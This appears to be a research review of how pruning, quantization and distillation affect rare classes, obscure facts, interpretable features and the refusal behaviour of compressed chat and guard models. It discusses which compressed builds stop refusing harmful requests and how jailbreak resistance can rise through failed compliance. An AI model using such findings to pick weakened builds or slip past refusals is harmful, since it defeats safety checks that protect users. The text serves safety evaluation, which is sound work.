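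Exemplar counts have a noise floor too. Going from 32 bits to 16 hardly changes a network's output, yet the 16-bit networks had 2,019 exemplars, more than the networks with 30% of their weights removed. Hooker and colleagues trained a separate population for each compression method, so most of those 2,019 images probably changed label because a different set of 30 networks voted on them. Comparing two populations of uncompressed networks would have measured the noise floor directly. If it is around 2,000, heavy pruning accounts for roughly 3,000 of its 5,136 exemplars, and those 3,000 are 6% of the test images.

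Hooker and colleagues concluded that quantization does less uneven damage than pruning, but their comparison isn't evidence of this for networks of equal accuracy. They cited 119 shifted classes at 8 bits against 637 at 90% sparsity, but the 90% sparse networks had also lost far more accuracy. Fixed-point 8-bit networks and 30% pruned networks had the same accuracy, 76.46%, and quantization shifted 119 classes while pruning shifted 68.

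### Exemplars are difficult, but are they rare?

Even before compression, networks were less accurate on the exemplars than on the test set as a whole. They scored 39.81% on the exemplars from 90% pruning, compared with 76.75% on the whole test set, and only 26.21% on those from 30% pruning. The close-decisions hypothesis predicts lower accuracy on the exemplars from milder pruning, since milder compression should change only closer decisions. On CelebA, where the network only had to decide whether a celebrity was blond, accuracy on exemplars was close to 50% at most levels of pruning, as we would expect if those decisions were nearly tied.

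To find out what makes these exemplars hard, Hooker and colleagues showed 1,230 images, half of them exemplars, to 85 people who did not know which were which.

| What people saw in the image | Exemplars | Other images |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or inadequate label | 20.05% | 8.90% |
| Several objects | 59.15% | 39.53% |
| Needs a fine distinction, such as rock crab or fiddler crab | 43.55% | 8.9% |
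| Abstract depiction, such as a cartoon | 5.76% | 3.43% |
| Blur, overlaid text or other corruption | 13.72% | 14.37% |

Most of these properties concern ambiguity rather than rarity. An ordinary photograph of a canoe and a paddle has two reasonable labels, but only one counts as correct in ImageNet. ImageNet's classes also have similar numbers of training images, so class size can explain little of the pattern. Abstract depictions come closest to being rare in the ordinary sense, and they made up a small share of both groups.

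Pruning also reduced accuracy more on altered photographs than on clean ones. With 90% of the weights removed, accuracy fell by 5% of its original value on clean images, 8% on brightened ones and 40% on images with impulse noise (random black and white specks). A safety test made only of well-written requests might similarly miss damage that appears with misspellings or odd formatting, though the effect may differ for text.

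Other studies have tried to separate rarity from difficulty. *Prune Responsibly* (2020) fitted a regression to the class accuracies of many pruned networks, controlling for each class's accuracy before pruning. Rarity and complexity were each associated with lower accuracy after pruning, even when the other was controlled for. *Recall Distortion in Neural Network Pruning and the Undecayed Pruning Algorithm* (2022) introduced a measure of whether pruning widens existing gaps between classes. It subtracts overall accuracy from a class's recall, divides the result by overall accuracy, and compares the scores before and after pruning. For example, a class with 60% recall in a network with 80% accuracy scores −0.25. If pruning lowers these figures to 50% and 76%, the score becomes −0.34, about 1.4 times as large, so the gap has widened.

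Uneven damage can also come from a poor pruning method. *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026) studied small networks that detect intrusions on connected devices. Most of the uneven loss came from layer-by-layer pruning that left the input layer with too few weights. Developers can remove this cause, but a smaller uneven loss remained. The finding doesn't overturn the earlier ImageNet results, because those networks had a much larger first layer, which the usual implementation leaves unpruned. Still, a monitor that loses its rarest categories may need a better pruning method more than it needs extra weights.

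### Rare diseases

Medical images allow a better test of rarity because some conditions are hundreds of times as common as others. *How Does Pruning Impact Long-Tailed Multi-Label Medical Image Classifiers?* (2023) found that chest X-ray classifiers could lose up to 60% of their weights before overall performance dropped. A disease's frequency strongly predicted when performance on it began to drop and by how much. But radiologists also judged the images whose predicted labels changed after pruning to be lower in quality, harder to diagnose and more often mislabeled in the dataset.

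Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, asked whether this pattern depends on the pruning method. They used two datasets:

- NIH-CXR-LT has 20 chest X-ray classes and 78,506 training images. The most common class has 44,625 of them and the rarest has 88, a ratio of 507 to 1.
- ISIC-2019 has eight kinds of skin lesion and 21,532 training images. Its most common class is 54 times as frequent as its rarest.

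They trained ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 on each dataset and applied four pruning methods at sparsities from 0 to 95% in steps of five points, with three random seeds, for a total of 960 configurations. Magnitude pruning removed the smallest weights from fully trained networks, and random pruning removed weights from them at random. SNIP and GraSP used gradients to choose which weights to remove before the networks learned the medical task, and training then continued with the remaining weights.

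For every class, they recorded the lowest sparsity at which average precision, a summary of precision and recall over all thresholds, fell by at least 20% of its original value. Rare classes generally reached that point at lower sparsity than frequent ones, under all four methods and with both datasets and networks. Rare classes also tended to lose more at 95% sparsity. The severity varied by method. SNIP preserved performance best, while random pruning badly degraded most classes at low sparsity. Magnitude pruning preserved performance at moderate sparsity, but performance dropped sharply beyond that.

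Khalid and colleagues' result is the best evidence here that rare classes suffer first, and it agrees with the theory of group-level loss, but their measure exaggerates the effect. The rarest chest condition in the test set has only 55 positive images, so its average precision varies more than that of a class with thousands. A noisy score is more likely to dip 20% below its starting point by chance at some sparsity, and they recorded the first such dip. They also did not match classes on difficulty or decision margin. They suggest that the network builds up redundant features for frequent diseases during training but depends on fewer for rare ones, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

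### Do language models lose obscure facts first?

The best-known result in the other direction comes from *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* by Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), who are not the team that proposed shrinking margins. They compressed Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B with 11 quantization and pruning methods, then asked the models factual questions without any reference text. They divided the roughly 14,000 questions in one set, PopQA, into three equal groups by how often people view the Wikipedia page of the person or thing in the question.

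Llama remained most accurate on popular facts until the model collapsed. Before compression, it answered 26.0% of all PopQA questions correctly, and its accuracy was about 30 points higher on popular facts than on the other two groups. Wu and colleagues also measured retention, which is each group's accuracy after compression divided by its accuracy before. The order reversed on this measure. When pruning kept two of every four weights, or four of every eight, retention of obscure facts was 23 to 40 points above the model's overall retention, while retention of popular facts was 4 to 14 points below it.

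The abstract presents this as a general result, but the results in the body of the paper are more mixed. On PopQA, obscure facts had higher retention than popular ones in 104 of 105 combinations of model and compression setting. On Head-to-Tail, a second set of 18,171 questions, the same was true in 82 of 105. Under the three standard 4-bit methods, GPTQ, AWQ and OmniQuant, every PopQA group stayed within 5.3 points of overall retention, and the introduction says that moderate compression preserves the three groups at comparable rates. The 105 combinations share three models and one set of questions, so they provide much less independent evidence than 105 separate experiments would.

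### Could lucky guesses explain it?

Retention can overstate how much knowledge survives compression when some of a group's correct answers are guesses. Wu and colleagues counted a response as correct if it contained any accepted answer. A model that knows nothing about an obscure politician may still give the right occupation, because "politician" is a reasonable guess for many names. If compression doesn't change these default guesses, the correct answers they produce will look like well-preserved knowledge.

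The following invented example uses starting accuracies close to Llama's. It assumes that the model gets eight of every 100 questions in each group right through default guesses, that compression leaves all of those answers correct, and that it erases 40% of real knowledge regardless of popularity.

| Correct answers per 100 questions | Popular facts | Obscure facts |
|---|---|---|
| Before compression | 46 | 16 |
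| From default guesses | 8 | 8 |
| From knowledge | 38 | 8 |
| Knowledge left after compression | 22.8 | 4.8 |
| Total after compression | 30.8 | 12.8 |
| Retention | 67% | 80% |

Obscure facts appear 13 points better preserved even though the model lost the same share of knowledge in both groups. If it had lost two thirds of its obscure knowledge and 40% of its popular knowledge, the two groups would have shown equal retention.

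When the developers' tool removed 5% of Llama's layers, the model lost 19.1% of its correct answers about the most obscure subjects, compared with 38 to 40% for the middle and popular groups. Guessing does not easily explain this difference. The model's initial accuracy was similar for the middle and most obscure groups, so guesses should have helped about as much with both. Guessing could explain the difference only if questions about the most obscure subjects are easier to guess, for instance because more of them are about occupations and fewer are about parents. Comparing the model with a baseline that always gives the most common answer to each type of question would settle this.

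A different measure of obscurity reverses the result. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) compressed activations to 4 bits in four language models and examined the questions that each model had answered correctly before compression. It measured a fact's obscurity by how many of the other three models also answered correctly. Compressed models lost correct answers far more often when fewer than three of the others had given them than when all three had. This held after controlling for the model's confidence in the correct answer, with an effect at least five standard errors from zero in every model.

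The two findings may be compatible. Several models are likely to share a default guess such as "politician", so guessable answers count as widely known facts under this measure, but can count as obscure ones under Wikipedia page views. However, an answer that only one model gets right may be a more random lucky guess, which any disturbance would undo. The check on confidence reduces this worry but does not remove it, because a single probability is an imperfect measure of how firmly a model knows something. The study also found that Gaussian noise removed more facts than the real quantization error did, so obscure facts seem to be easy to lose rather than singled out by quantization.

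### Confidence after the loss

A compressed model's confidence is a poor indicator of these losses. Wu and colleagues measured confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens of its answer. They calibrated this score on a fifth of the questions, so that answers scored 0.5 should be right about half the time, and tested it on the rest.

Under 4-bit GPTQ, Llama lost 22.3% of the PopQA answers it had originally got right. Its median confidence in the wrong answers that replaced them was 0.50 for obscure facts, 0.56 for moderately popular ones and 0.60 for popular ones. The original model was right only 26% of the time, so these scores make the new errors look more reliable than a typical answer actually was. At 2 bits, confidence fell to about 0.03, but the model had lost 97.3% of its correct answers, so the damage was already obvious.

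The higher confidence on popular facts appeared in only 55 of the 105 PopQA combinations and in 78 on Head-to-Tail. Testing the close-decisions hypothesis would require the model's confidence before compression in the facts that disappeared, which the study does not report. A model can be highly confident in a new answer even if its original margin was narrow, because rounding errors in many layers can make it strongly favour what was its second choice.

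For the same reason, low confidence is an unreliable sign of a compressed guard model's new mistakes. Developers can find these mistakes more reliably by comparing its classifications with the original model's on the same requests.

### Rare features inside the model

Compression may change how a model represents its input without changing its answers, which matters to anyone who reads those representations. One tool for reading them is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a weighted sum of a few directions from a dictionary of thousands. Each direction is called a feature, and many features respond to something recognisable, such as a topic or a grammatical form. A feature fires on a token when its weight is above zero.

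In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) pruned three models with one to two billion weights each and trained new autoencoders on the activations of each pruned copy. They counted an original feature as surviving if it and a feature of the pruned model were each other's closest match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Rare features survived far more often than frequent ones. After they removed 30% of Gemma 3 1B's weights, 76.0% of the features in the rarest fifth survived, compared with 14.6% in the most frequent fifth. In 11 of 17 conditions, the survival rate fell at every step from the rarest fifth to the most frequent.

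The method casts doubt on this result. Two autoencoders trained on the same unpruned model from different random starts matched on only 2.7% of their features for Gemma 3 1B and 2.3% for Llama 3.2 1B, while autoencoders from an unpruned and a lightly pruned model matched on 50 to 80%. Borobia and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign that they are measuring real effects of pruning, but pruning cannot make a model more similar to the original than the original is to itself. More likely, the autoencoders in the pruning comparisons shared a random starting point, since those comparisons used one reference seed. Features that rarely fire receive few updates, so they would stay close to their starting directions in both autoencoders and match regardless of pruning's effect.

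Other results fit this explanation. Removing half of Llama 3.2 1B's weights by magnitude raised its perplexity from 17.7 to 2,583, leaving it barely able to predict text, yet 77.2% of its rarest features still counted as survivors. Comparing autoencoders trained with different seeds across the two models would test the explanation.

Borobia and colleagues also found that surviving features mattered no more to a model's output than lost ones. Deleting one feature of either kind changed the output by almost the same amount, with differences of at most 1.2%. This measurement too may have missed a real difference, because each deletion replaced the model's activations with the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction, which in Gemma 3 failed to capture 37% of the variance. That error is the same whichever feature is deleted and could easily hide the effect of a single one.

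In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) avoids the matching problem by applying the same fixed autoencoder to the original and quantized models' activations. Duan runs both models on the same tokens and correlates each feature's values in one with its values in the other. A feature counts as surviving if the correlation is above 0.9, degraded if it is between 0.5 and 0.9, and damaged if it is lower.

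| Gemma 2 2B, rounded to nearest | Change in perplexity | Survived | Degraded | Damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | +2.6% | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0% |
| 7 bits | −5.6% | 81.3% | 18.7% | 0% |
| 6 bits | +4.0% | 51.3% | 48.7% | 0% |
| 5 bits | +17.7% | 27.7% | 66.4% | 5.9% |
| 4 bits | +46.1% | 12.4% | 32.9% | 54.7% |

At 7 bits, perplexity improved while nearly a fifth of the features degraded. The improvement deserves little weight, because the unquantized model's perplexity was 458.5, or 46.4 when Duan gave it longer stretches of text. Gemma 2 9B, a larger model in the same family, scored 10.2 on text from the same collection in Wu and colleagues' tests. Something about Duan's set-up made the unquantized model predict badly, and a small gain from such a baseline may not carry over to normal use. The finding that features degrade is better supported, since a smaller model, Pythia 70M, showed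 the same gradual decline.

Signal strength was the best single predictor of which features survived. At 6 bits, 5% of the Gemma features in the lowest quarter by peak activation survived, compared with 92% in the highest quarter. Magnitude pruning that raised perplexity by a similar amount damaged nearly the same features, and the damage scores for the two methods had a rank correlation of 0.98. A feature's vulnerability seems to depend more on the feature than on the compression method, at least for these simple methods.

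Duan also reports that, after controlling for activation strength, rarer features survive better. But one of the controls is a feature's average activation over all tokens, including those where it does not fire. A feature that fires with strength 1 on 1% of tokens has the same average as one that fires with strength 5 on 0.2%. Among features with equal averages, the rarer ones therefore fire more strongly, so their apparent advantage may again be due to signal strength.

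Neither study tested the rarest features. Duan excluded features that fire on 0.1% of tokens or fewer, which removed 56% of Gemma's dictionary. A feature specific to one nerve agent would almost certainly fire that rarely in ordinary text.

### Four properties that often occur together

The findings conflict partly because researchers use "rare" to mean different things. An input can be rare, difficult, faint or close to a decision boundary, and each of these can occur without the others.

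| Property | How to measure it | A harmful request that might have it |
|---|---|---|
| Rare | Number of similar training examples | A plain request to make an obscure toxin |
| Difficult | Error rate, or disagreement among human labellers | A chemistry question that experts classify differently |
| Faint | Peak strength of the relevant feature | A long, harmless document with one dangerous instruction |
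| Close | Distance between the original's score and its threshold | A request that the original refuses six times in ten |

*Reducing Class Bias In Data-Balanced Datasets Through Hardness-Based Resampling* (2025) similarly distinguishes imbalance in the number of examples from imbalance in difficulty, and treats the first as one cause of the second. A common class can be hard to classify when the distinctions are fine, as in ImageNet, and a rare class can be easy if it looks unlike any other.

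A model's confidence alone is not enough to distinguish rare inputs from confusing ones. D'souza, Nussbaum and colleagues (2021), in *A Tale Of Two Long Tails*, trained image classifiers on data in which 20% of the examples were unusual and another 20% had shuffled labels. By the end of ordinary training, the classifiers had similarly low confidence on both groups. When the training also included flipped and cropped copies of the images, the classifiers had more examples to learn from, and their confidence rose on the unusual images. It mostly stayed low on the mislabelled ones, since extra copies do not correct a wrong label.

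The distinction affects what a developer should do about a compressed guard model. If the model misses an obscure hazard because training covered the subject thinly, more examples may help it detect that hazard again. If its verdicts change on questions where the safety policy is vague, more data with inconsistent labels will not help, but a clearer policy might.

A model damaged by compression may fall back on its most common outputs, which could explain both the disease results and the surprising results on facts. In a disease classifier, the common output is "no finding" or a frequent disease, so performance on rare diseases drops. In a factual test, the common output may be a stock answer that happens to be correct for some obscure subjects, so the model appears to remember them. None of these studies tested this directly, but they could by checking whether a compressed model's new answers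 are more common overall than the ones they replaced.

### What carries over to rare harmful requests

Guard models resemble the disease classifiers most closely. They assign inputs to categories, their training data contains far more examples of some hazards than others, and most of their inputs in use are safe. If compression makes them more likely to give their most common output, they will miss more harmful requests, especially in categories with few training examples. Developers should therefore measure recall for each kind of hazard as well as overall.

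Chat models are harder to predict. If a model uses one refusal direction for many kinds of harm, it can use what it learned from common hazards to recognise a request about an unfamiliar one as harmful in general. Models may also differ in whether they answer or refuse when they can't tell harmful requests from harmless ones. In the key-value cache experiments, heavy compression made some models answer nearly everything, while Yi 1.5 9B began refusing most harmless requests that resembled harmful ones.

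Losing obscure facts could also make a model less safe or safer. A model that has lost information about a toxin's effects may fail to recognize a dangerous question about it. The model may also have lost information about how to make the toxin, in which case complying would do less harm. Counting refusals measures only the first effect, so tests on rare hazards should also measure whether the answers would work.

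Differences in the amount of compression further limit the comparison between image networks and chat models. Much of the uneven damage in image networks appeared when pruning had removed 70 to 95% of the weights, while people usually run chat models at 4 to 8 bits. The closest evidence from language models in that range is mixed and does not concern refusal. Under standard 4-bit weight quantization, models retained facts nearly equally across popularity groups, but with 4-bit activations they lost more of the less widely known facts.

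Any direct test will need many examples of each hazard. The rarest chest condition has only 55 positive images, so a measured recall of 80% has a margin of error of about 11 points either way. Testing the original and compressed models on the same images reduces the uncertainty in the difference between them, because only the decisions that changed contribute to it. Even so, if the compressed model missed three images that the original had caught, and caught none that the original had missed, recall would fall by more than five points and a standard significance test would not rule out chance.

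## Audits of refusal and bias in compressed chat models

Most of the evidence on whether compressed chat models still refuse harmful requests comes from audits. An auditor takes several models, makes several compressed versions of each, gives the originals and the compressed versions the same prompts, and has a judge label the replies. The judge may be a search for phrases such as "I cannot", a classifier, another language model or a person.

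An audit can show that a compressed build refuses less often than the original model. It rarely shows why, because builds of the same model can differ in bit width, rounding method, calibration text and the software that runs them. Few audits include a copy of the model with equally large random changes to its weights, so they can't show whether refusal is unusually fragile or whether any change of that size would weaken it. Errors by the judges who classify responses can also look like changes in the model's behaviour.

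Xu, Gupta and colleagues warned early, in *Beyond Perplexity* (2024), that perplexity is a poor guide to a compressed model's safety. Later audits tested whether other quality scores are better guides.

### Builds that kept their quality but stopped refusing

Kadadekar's June 2026 audit covers 51 combinations of model and format. The six models are Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 7B, Phi-2 and Mistral 7B. Six combinations are baselines, at 16 bits where possible and otherwise at the highest precision available. The other 45 consist of 34 GGUF builds, from 8 bits down to 2, and eleven 4-bit builds made with AWQ or GPTQ.

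The audit tested the common shortcut of skipping a build's safety tests if its quality has held up. The main quality score was BERTScore, which uses another model's representations of words to measure how closely a reply matches a reference answer. Kadadekar classed a build as a hidden danger if its quality rose or fell by no more than 2 points while its refusal rate fell by at least 10 points. Nine builds met this rule, including seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds. A tenth build narrowly missed it because its quality fell by 2.12 points.

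| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore | Change in refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.49 | −68.18 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.27 | −61.82 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.21 | −55.45 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.83 | −22.73 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.00 | −20.91 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.46 | −15.91 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Q3_K_S (3-bit GGUF) | +0.98 | −13.64 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.26 | −12.27 |
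| Qwen 2.5 7B | Q2_K (2-bit GGUF) | +2.39 | −12.27 |
| Mistral 7B (near miss) | Q2_K (2-bit GGUF) | −2.12 | −11.36 |

These refusal changes are all multiples of 1/220, which implies 220 prompts per build. Even the smallest loss among the AWQ and GPTQ builds in the table, 12.27 points, is a net loss of 27 refusals, too many to explain by the choice of prompts. The AWQ and GPTQ builds of Qwen 1.5B lost quality as well as refusal, so a quality test would have caught them. Of the 11, only the two builds of Qwen 7B passed.

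Most GGUF builds changed much less. Kadadekar also had a language model, Gemma 3 12B, label the replies, and by its labels the refusal rate of builds in the popular Q4_K_M format changed by at most 2.73 percentage points, or six prompts in 220. The largest change was 8.18 points for Q3_K_S and 16.36 for Q2_K, compared with 56.82 for AWQ and 51.36 for GPTQ. Kadadekar still rejected one of the six Q4_K_M builds after the full set of safety checks, so he recommends testing each build.

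The refusal changes in the table come from phrase matching, which can give very different results from the judge, Gemma. For Mistral's Q4_K_M build, the two methods' refusal rates differed by 65 points. Llama 1B's Q3_K_S build lost 13.64 points by phrase matching, but no Q3_K_S build moved by more than 8.18 points by the judge's labels, so it would not meet the 10-point rule under those labels. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, agreed with Gemma on 89.9% of 11,470 replies, and Kadadekar reports that using its labels did not change the class of any of the ten builds. The worst AWQ and GPTQ losses exceed 50 points by either method.

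Kadadekar also correlated quality with safety within each model. For all 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure, the correlation was positive in some models and negative in others. If each sign were a coin toss, all six models would agree on a given pairing only about 3% of the time, so mixed signs would be expected if quality and safety were unrelated. The mixed signs make quality a bad substitute for a safety test, but they don't show that the relationship truly reverses from one model to another.

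### Can 4-bit rounding explain a 68-point loss?

Rounding error alone probably does not explain the largest losses. Q2_K stores weights far more coarsely than 4-bit AWQ or GPTQ, yet no Q2_K build changed judged refusal by more than 16.36 points. The two 4-bit builds of Llama 1B also gained more than 8 points of BERTScore. Rounding a small model's weights seldom improves its answers, so the gain suggests that the style, length or format of the replies changed.

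A difference in chat templates could produce both effects. A chat template adds markers around a prompt to show where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. Kadadekar ran the GGUF builds through Ollama, which normally applies the template itself, and made the others with AutoAWQ and AutoGPTQ, where the experimenter usually has to apply it. Without the markers, a chat model may continue the user's text instead of replying, and may refuse far less often. The paper does not specify the template, so this explanation is only a possibility. Running the 16-bit originals through the same software and template as the AWQ and GPTQ builds would test this explanation.

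The Llama 1B collapse may not be a general effect of 4-bit weights. In another audit, Li, Huang and colleagues gave 100 harmful prompts to the same model and to an NF4 build of it, and the build answered only five of the prompts that the original had refused (*The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*, 2026). This audit used different prompts and a different rounding method, so it is not a replication, but Llama 1B can evidently keep most of its refusals at 4 bits.

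Calibration text is another possible cause, since AWQ and GPTQ use it and NF4 does not. Kadadekar does not name the text used, and the choice can matter a great deal. When von Rad and colleagues replaced AWQ's default calibration text with reasoning problems, Qwen 2.5 7B's score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, fell from 79.55 to 54.67, although both builds had 4-bit weights. Calibrating on reasoning problems probably wouldn't damage refusal in exactly the same way, but an audit that tests one AWQ build per model can't separate the effect of the method from that of its calibration text. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied both in *Assessing Safety Risks and Quantization-aware Safety Patching for Quantized Large Language Models*, and also proposed a way to restore lost refusals.

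The results may not extend to larger models. The three losses above 50 points all occurred in models with fewer than 3 billion weights, and no model in the audit had much more than 7 billion. Size cannot explain the difference between formats, however, because Kadadekar compressed the same models in each format.

Kadadekar then looked for a cause inside the models, using the six 16-bit originals and the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds. The refusal direction in every build had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with the original's, even in builds that had stopped refusing most harmful requests. First-token uncertainty and confidence calibration also failed to separate the dangerous builds from the rest. The stable direction is what one would expect if the weights were fine and the prompt format was wrong. But it doesn't prove that refusal was intact inside the model, because harmful requests might no longer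 push the activations as far along that direction.

Kadadekar found that the 5% of neurons in each layer whose activity differed most between harmful and harmless prompts had 1.39 times as much quantization error as other neurons. The ratio was about the same in dangerous and safe builds, so it can't explain which builds lost their refusals. It may also have little to do with safety, because neurons whose activity differs greatly between any two subjects are likely to be strongly active, and strongly active neurons may have larger errors in general. Selecting neurons by the contrast between, say, cookery and sport would show whether the ratio is specific to harm.

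### A screen based on the wording of refusals

Quality scores and internal measurements both failed to identify the dangerous builds, so Kadadekar proposed screening builds by the wording of their refusals. A model that reliably refuses often starts its refusals in the same few ways. In the damaged builds, the openings became more varied and the refusals became longer.

The screen, called the Refusal Template Stability Index, compares four features of a build's refusals with the original's: the share that start with the most common opening, the share of openings that are unique, how evenly openings are spread, and the average length. It scales the size of each change to between 0 and 1, using the smallest and largest changes in the whole audit, then adds the four, weighting each by how closely it tracked refusal loss. In the GPTQ build of Llama 1B, which scored 0.43, the share of refusals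 with the most common opening fell by 33.5 percentage points and the average refusal grew by about 68 tokens.

With a cutoff of 0.10, the index flagged 22 of the 45 builds, including all ten dangerous builds in the table above. Because there were only ten, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate extends down to 72%. Kadadekar chose the features, weights and cutoff using the same 45 builds. Refitting the weights while leaving out one build at a time gave the same result. However, this check kept the features and cutoff fixed, and other builds of the same model stayed in the data. A single feature, the change in the share of unique openings, identified nine of the ten dangerous builds.

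The index also saves less work than a screen should, because calculating it requires a developer to give the build harmful prompts and collect its refusals, which the developer could simply count instead. The index might still reveal drift before a build's refusal rate changes, but Kadadekar did not test it for that.

### Other audits find smaller losses

In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) found no collapse at 4 bits and no quantization method that was safest for every model. They built a 1,067-question test, OpenSafetyMini, by taking questions from an existing safety set, keeping those that GPT-4o rated as more likely than not to be refused, and removing poor ones by hand. A language model judged whether each reply was safe and agreed with human experts 92% of the time.

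| Safe replies on OpenSafetyMini | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 84.8% |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 89.5% | 83.1% |
| QUIK, 4 bits | 93.3% | 76.4% |
| QuIP#, 4 bits | 84.4% | 79.5% |
| AQLM, 2 bits | 89.0% | 77.9% |
| QuIP#, 2 bits | 84.3% | 70.1% |

QUIK, which leaves the most sensitive parts of the weight matrices unquantized, was the best 4-bit method for Llama and the worst for Mistral. AQLM and QuIP# round several weights together to an entry in a shared list instead of rounding each weight separately. Llama was safer when compressed to 2 bits with AQLM than to 4 bits with QuIP#, so bit width is a poor predictor of safety even within one model.

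Five linguists also labelled Llama's replies by hand. By their labels, the share of safe replies was 11.8 percentage points lower for the 2-bit QuIP# build than for the original. Unsafe replies rose by 6.1 points, from 7.4% to 13.5%, and gibberish or endless repetition rose by 5.6 points, so nearly half of the apparent safety loss was a general breakdown in the model's writing.

von Rad and colleagues compared more kinds of compression, including distillation. On requests for help with misuse, the original Llama 3.1 8B refused 87.0% of the time. Its 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ builds refused slightly more often, at 87.1% and 88.7%. Removing half the weights with Wanda reduced refusal to 77.9%, or to 59.5% when the zeros had to follow a pattern that speeds up ordinary GPUs, two in every four weights. Two distilled models called Minitron, each with about half the original's weights, refused only 36%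 of the time. This fits the concern that distillation may not pass on refusal.

The study's main finding is that retained performance and overall safety score were almost uncorrelated across 17 compressed models (rank correlation −0.04). That result depends heavily on doubtful jailbreak figures, which make up a third of the safety score. Three Qwen builds all score 35.00 on jailbreak prompts, three Llama builds all score 90.97, and several of the jailbreak figures reappear as misuse figures for other builds. People checked 13 of the jailbreak replies and agreed with the automatic judge on only eight.

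The misuse figures suggest the opposite. Ranking the same 17 models by their average on the study's four performance scores gives a correlation of about 0.8 with the share of misuse refusals they kept. In this audit, models that lost more ability generally also lost more of their misuse refusals. The main exceptions were the distilled Llama models, which refused much less than pruned models with similar performance.

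### When compression seems to make a model safer

Some audits found that compressed models resist jailbreaks better. *Pruning for Protection* (2024) combined 225 malicious tasks with ten jailbreak prompts and used Wanda to prune three chat models. Removing up to 20% of the attention weights made Llama 2 Chat and Vicuna more resistant and hardly changed Mistral. *Compressed but Compromised?* (2025) covered more kinds of compression and found that resistance rose with 10 to 30% pruning and with quantization down to 4 bits, but fell with further compression.

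A compressed model may resist more jailbreaks without having become better at recognising harm. Jailbreaks often require a model to follow a complicated story, code or chain of reasoning, which a slightly damaged model may fail to do. Random noise could also raise the refusal rate if the original model answers most jailbreak prompts but comes close to refusing many of them.

*On the Efficiency-Safety Dilemma in Large Reasoning Models* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested the first of these explanations on three models that reason at length before they answer. It used two sets of 50 jailbreak prompts, and GPT-4o rated the harmfulness of each reply on a six-point scale. The study then divided the replies without harmful content into refusals and failed attempts, in which the model tried to comply but gave nothing usable. Compression usually increased failed attempts but rarely increased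 refusals.

The largest drops in harmfulness came when Yang and colleagues discarded most of the key-value cache without changing any weights. With one such method, the average harmfulness rating of a distilled 8-billion-weight Llama fell from 2.92 to 0.78 on one jailbreak set, while its score on AIME, a mathematics competition, fell from 46.7% to 20.0%. The refusal rate also fell under cache compression, even though the replies looked safer.

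Quantization had less consistent effects. The harmfulness rating of the 4-bit GPTQ build of the same Llama model fell from 0.70 to 0.10 on Mousetrap, where the prompts include scrambled text, but rose from 2.92 to 3.54 on the other set, H-CoT. A model that had become worse at unscrambling text but no better at refusing would produce this pattern. Most quantized and pruned builds of the larger QwQ 32B did slightly better at mathematics and gave slightly more harmful replies.

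It is unknown whether failed attempts also explain the earlier pruning results, since those models did not reason at length and Yang and colleagues report that the effect is specific to reasoning models. Audits that report improved resistance should therefore count refusals and failed attempts separately, because a model that tries to comply and fails may succeed when someone asks again in simpler words.

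### Pruning against quantization

In October 2026, Li and colleagues compared light pruning with 8-bit and 4-bit quantization in six models with 1 to 8 billion weights, using the same 100 harmful prompts for each. They reported how many decisions changed and how many refusals became answers. Subtracting the second number from the first gives the number of answers that became refusals.

| Average over six models | Decisions changed | Refusals lost | Refusals gained |
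|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit quantization | 7.2% | 3.2% | 4.0% |
| 4-bit quantization (NF4) | 13.3% | 5.7% | 7.7% |
| 10% of weights pruned | 10.5% | 4.7% | 5.8% |
| 20% of weights pruned | 14.0% | 7.3% | 6.7% |

Li and colleagues' counts don't support their conclusion that compression systematically weakens refusal. Across all 24 builds, 125 decisions changed from refusal to answer and 145 changed the other way. The 4-bit build of Llama 3.2 1B lost five refusals and gained 16. Only the builds with 20% of their weights pruned refused less on average, and the drop was less than one point.

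Churn of 7 to 14% still matters, because each lost refusal is a harmful answer that the original model would not have given. But the direction of the changes is uncertain, because the judge counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any of nine words or phrases, including "sorry", "illegal" and "dangerous". A model that answers a harmful request but adds a warning containing one of these terms would count as having refused.

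Quantization has a larger advantage over unstructured pruning than the percentages alone show, because pruning leaves scattered zeros that save no memory unless the software stores them in a special format. In von Rad and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 8B used 20.4 GB of GPU memory both before and after they removed half of its weights, but 10.5 GB with 4-bit weights. A developer short of memory therefore has little reason to choose unstructured pruning, whatever its effect on refusal. In the same tests, the pruned models also refused fewer misuse requests.

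Research on models that take images as well as text also points to greater damage from pruning than from quantization. Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, compared 50% pruning by Wanda with 4-bit quantization by plain rounding. In their main experiments, they compressed the parts of a model that process an image and pass the result to the part that writes the reply, which they left uncompressed. Pruning kept most of the model's internal features but rotated or weakened many of them. Quantization replaced more features with new ones, but the surviving features pointed in nearly their original directions.

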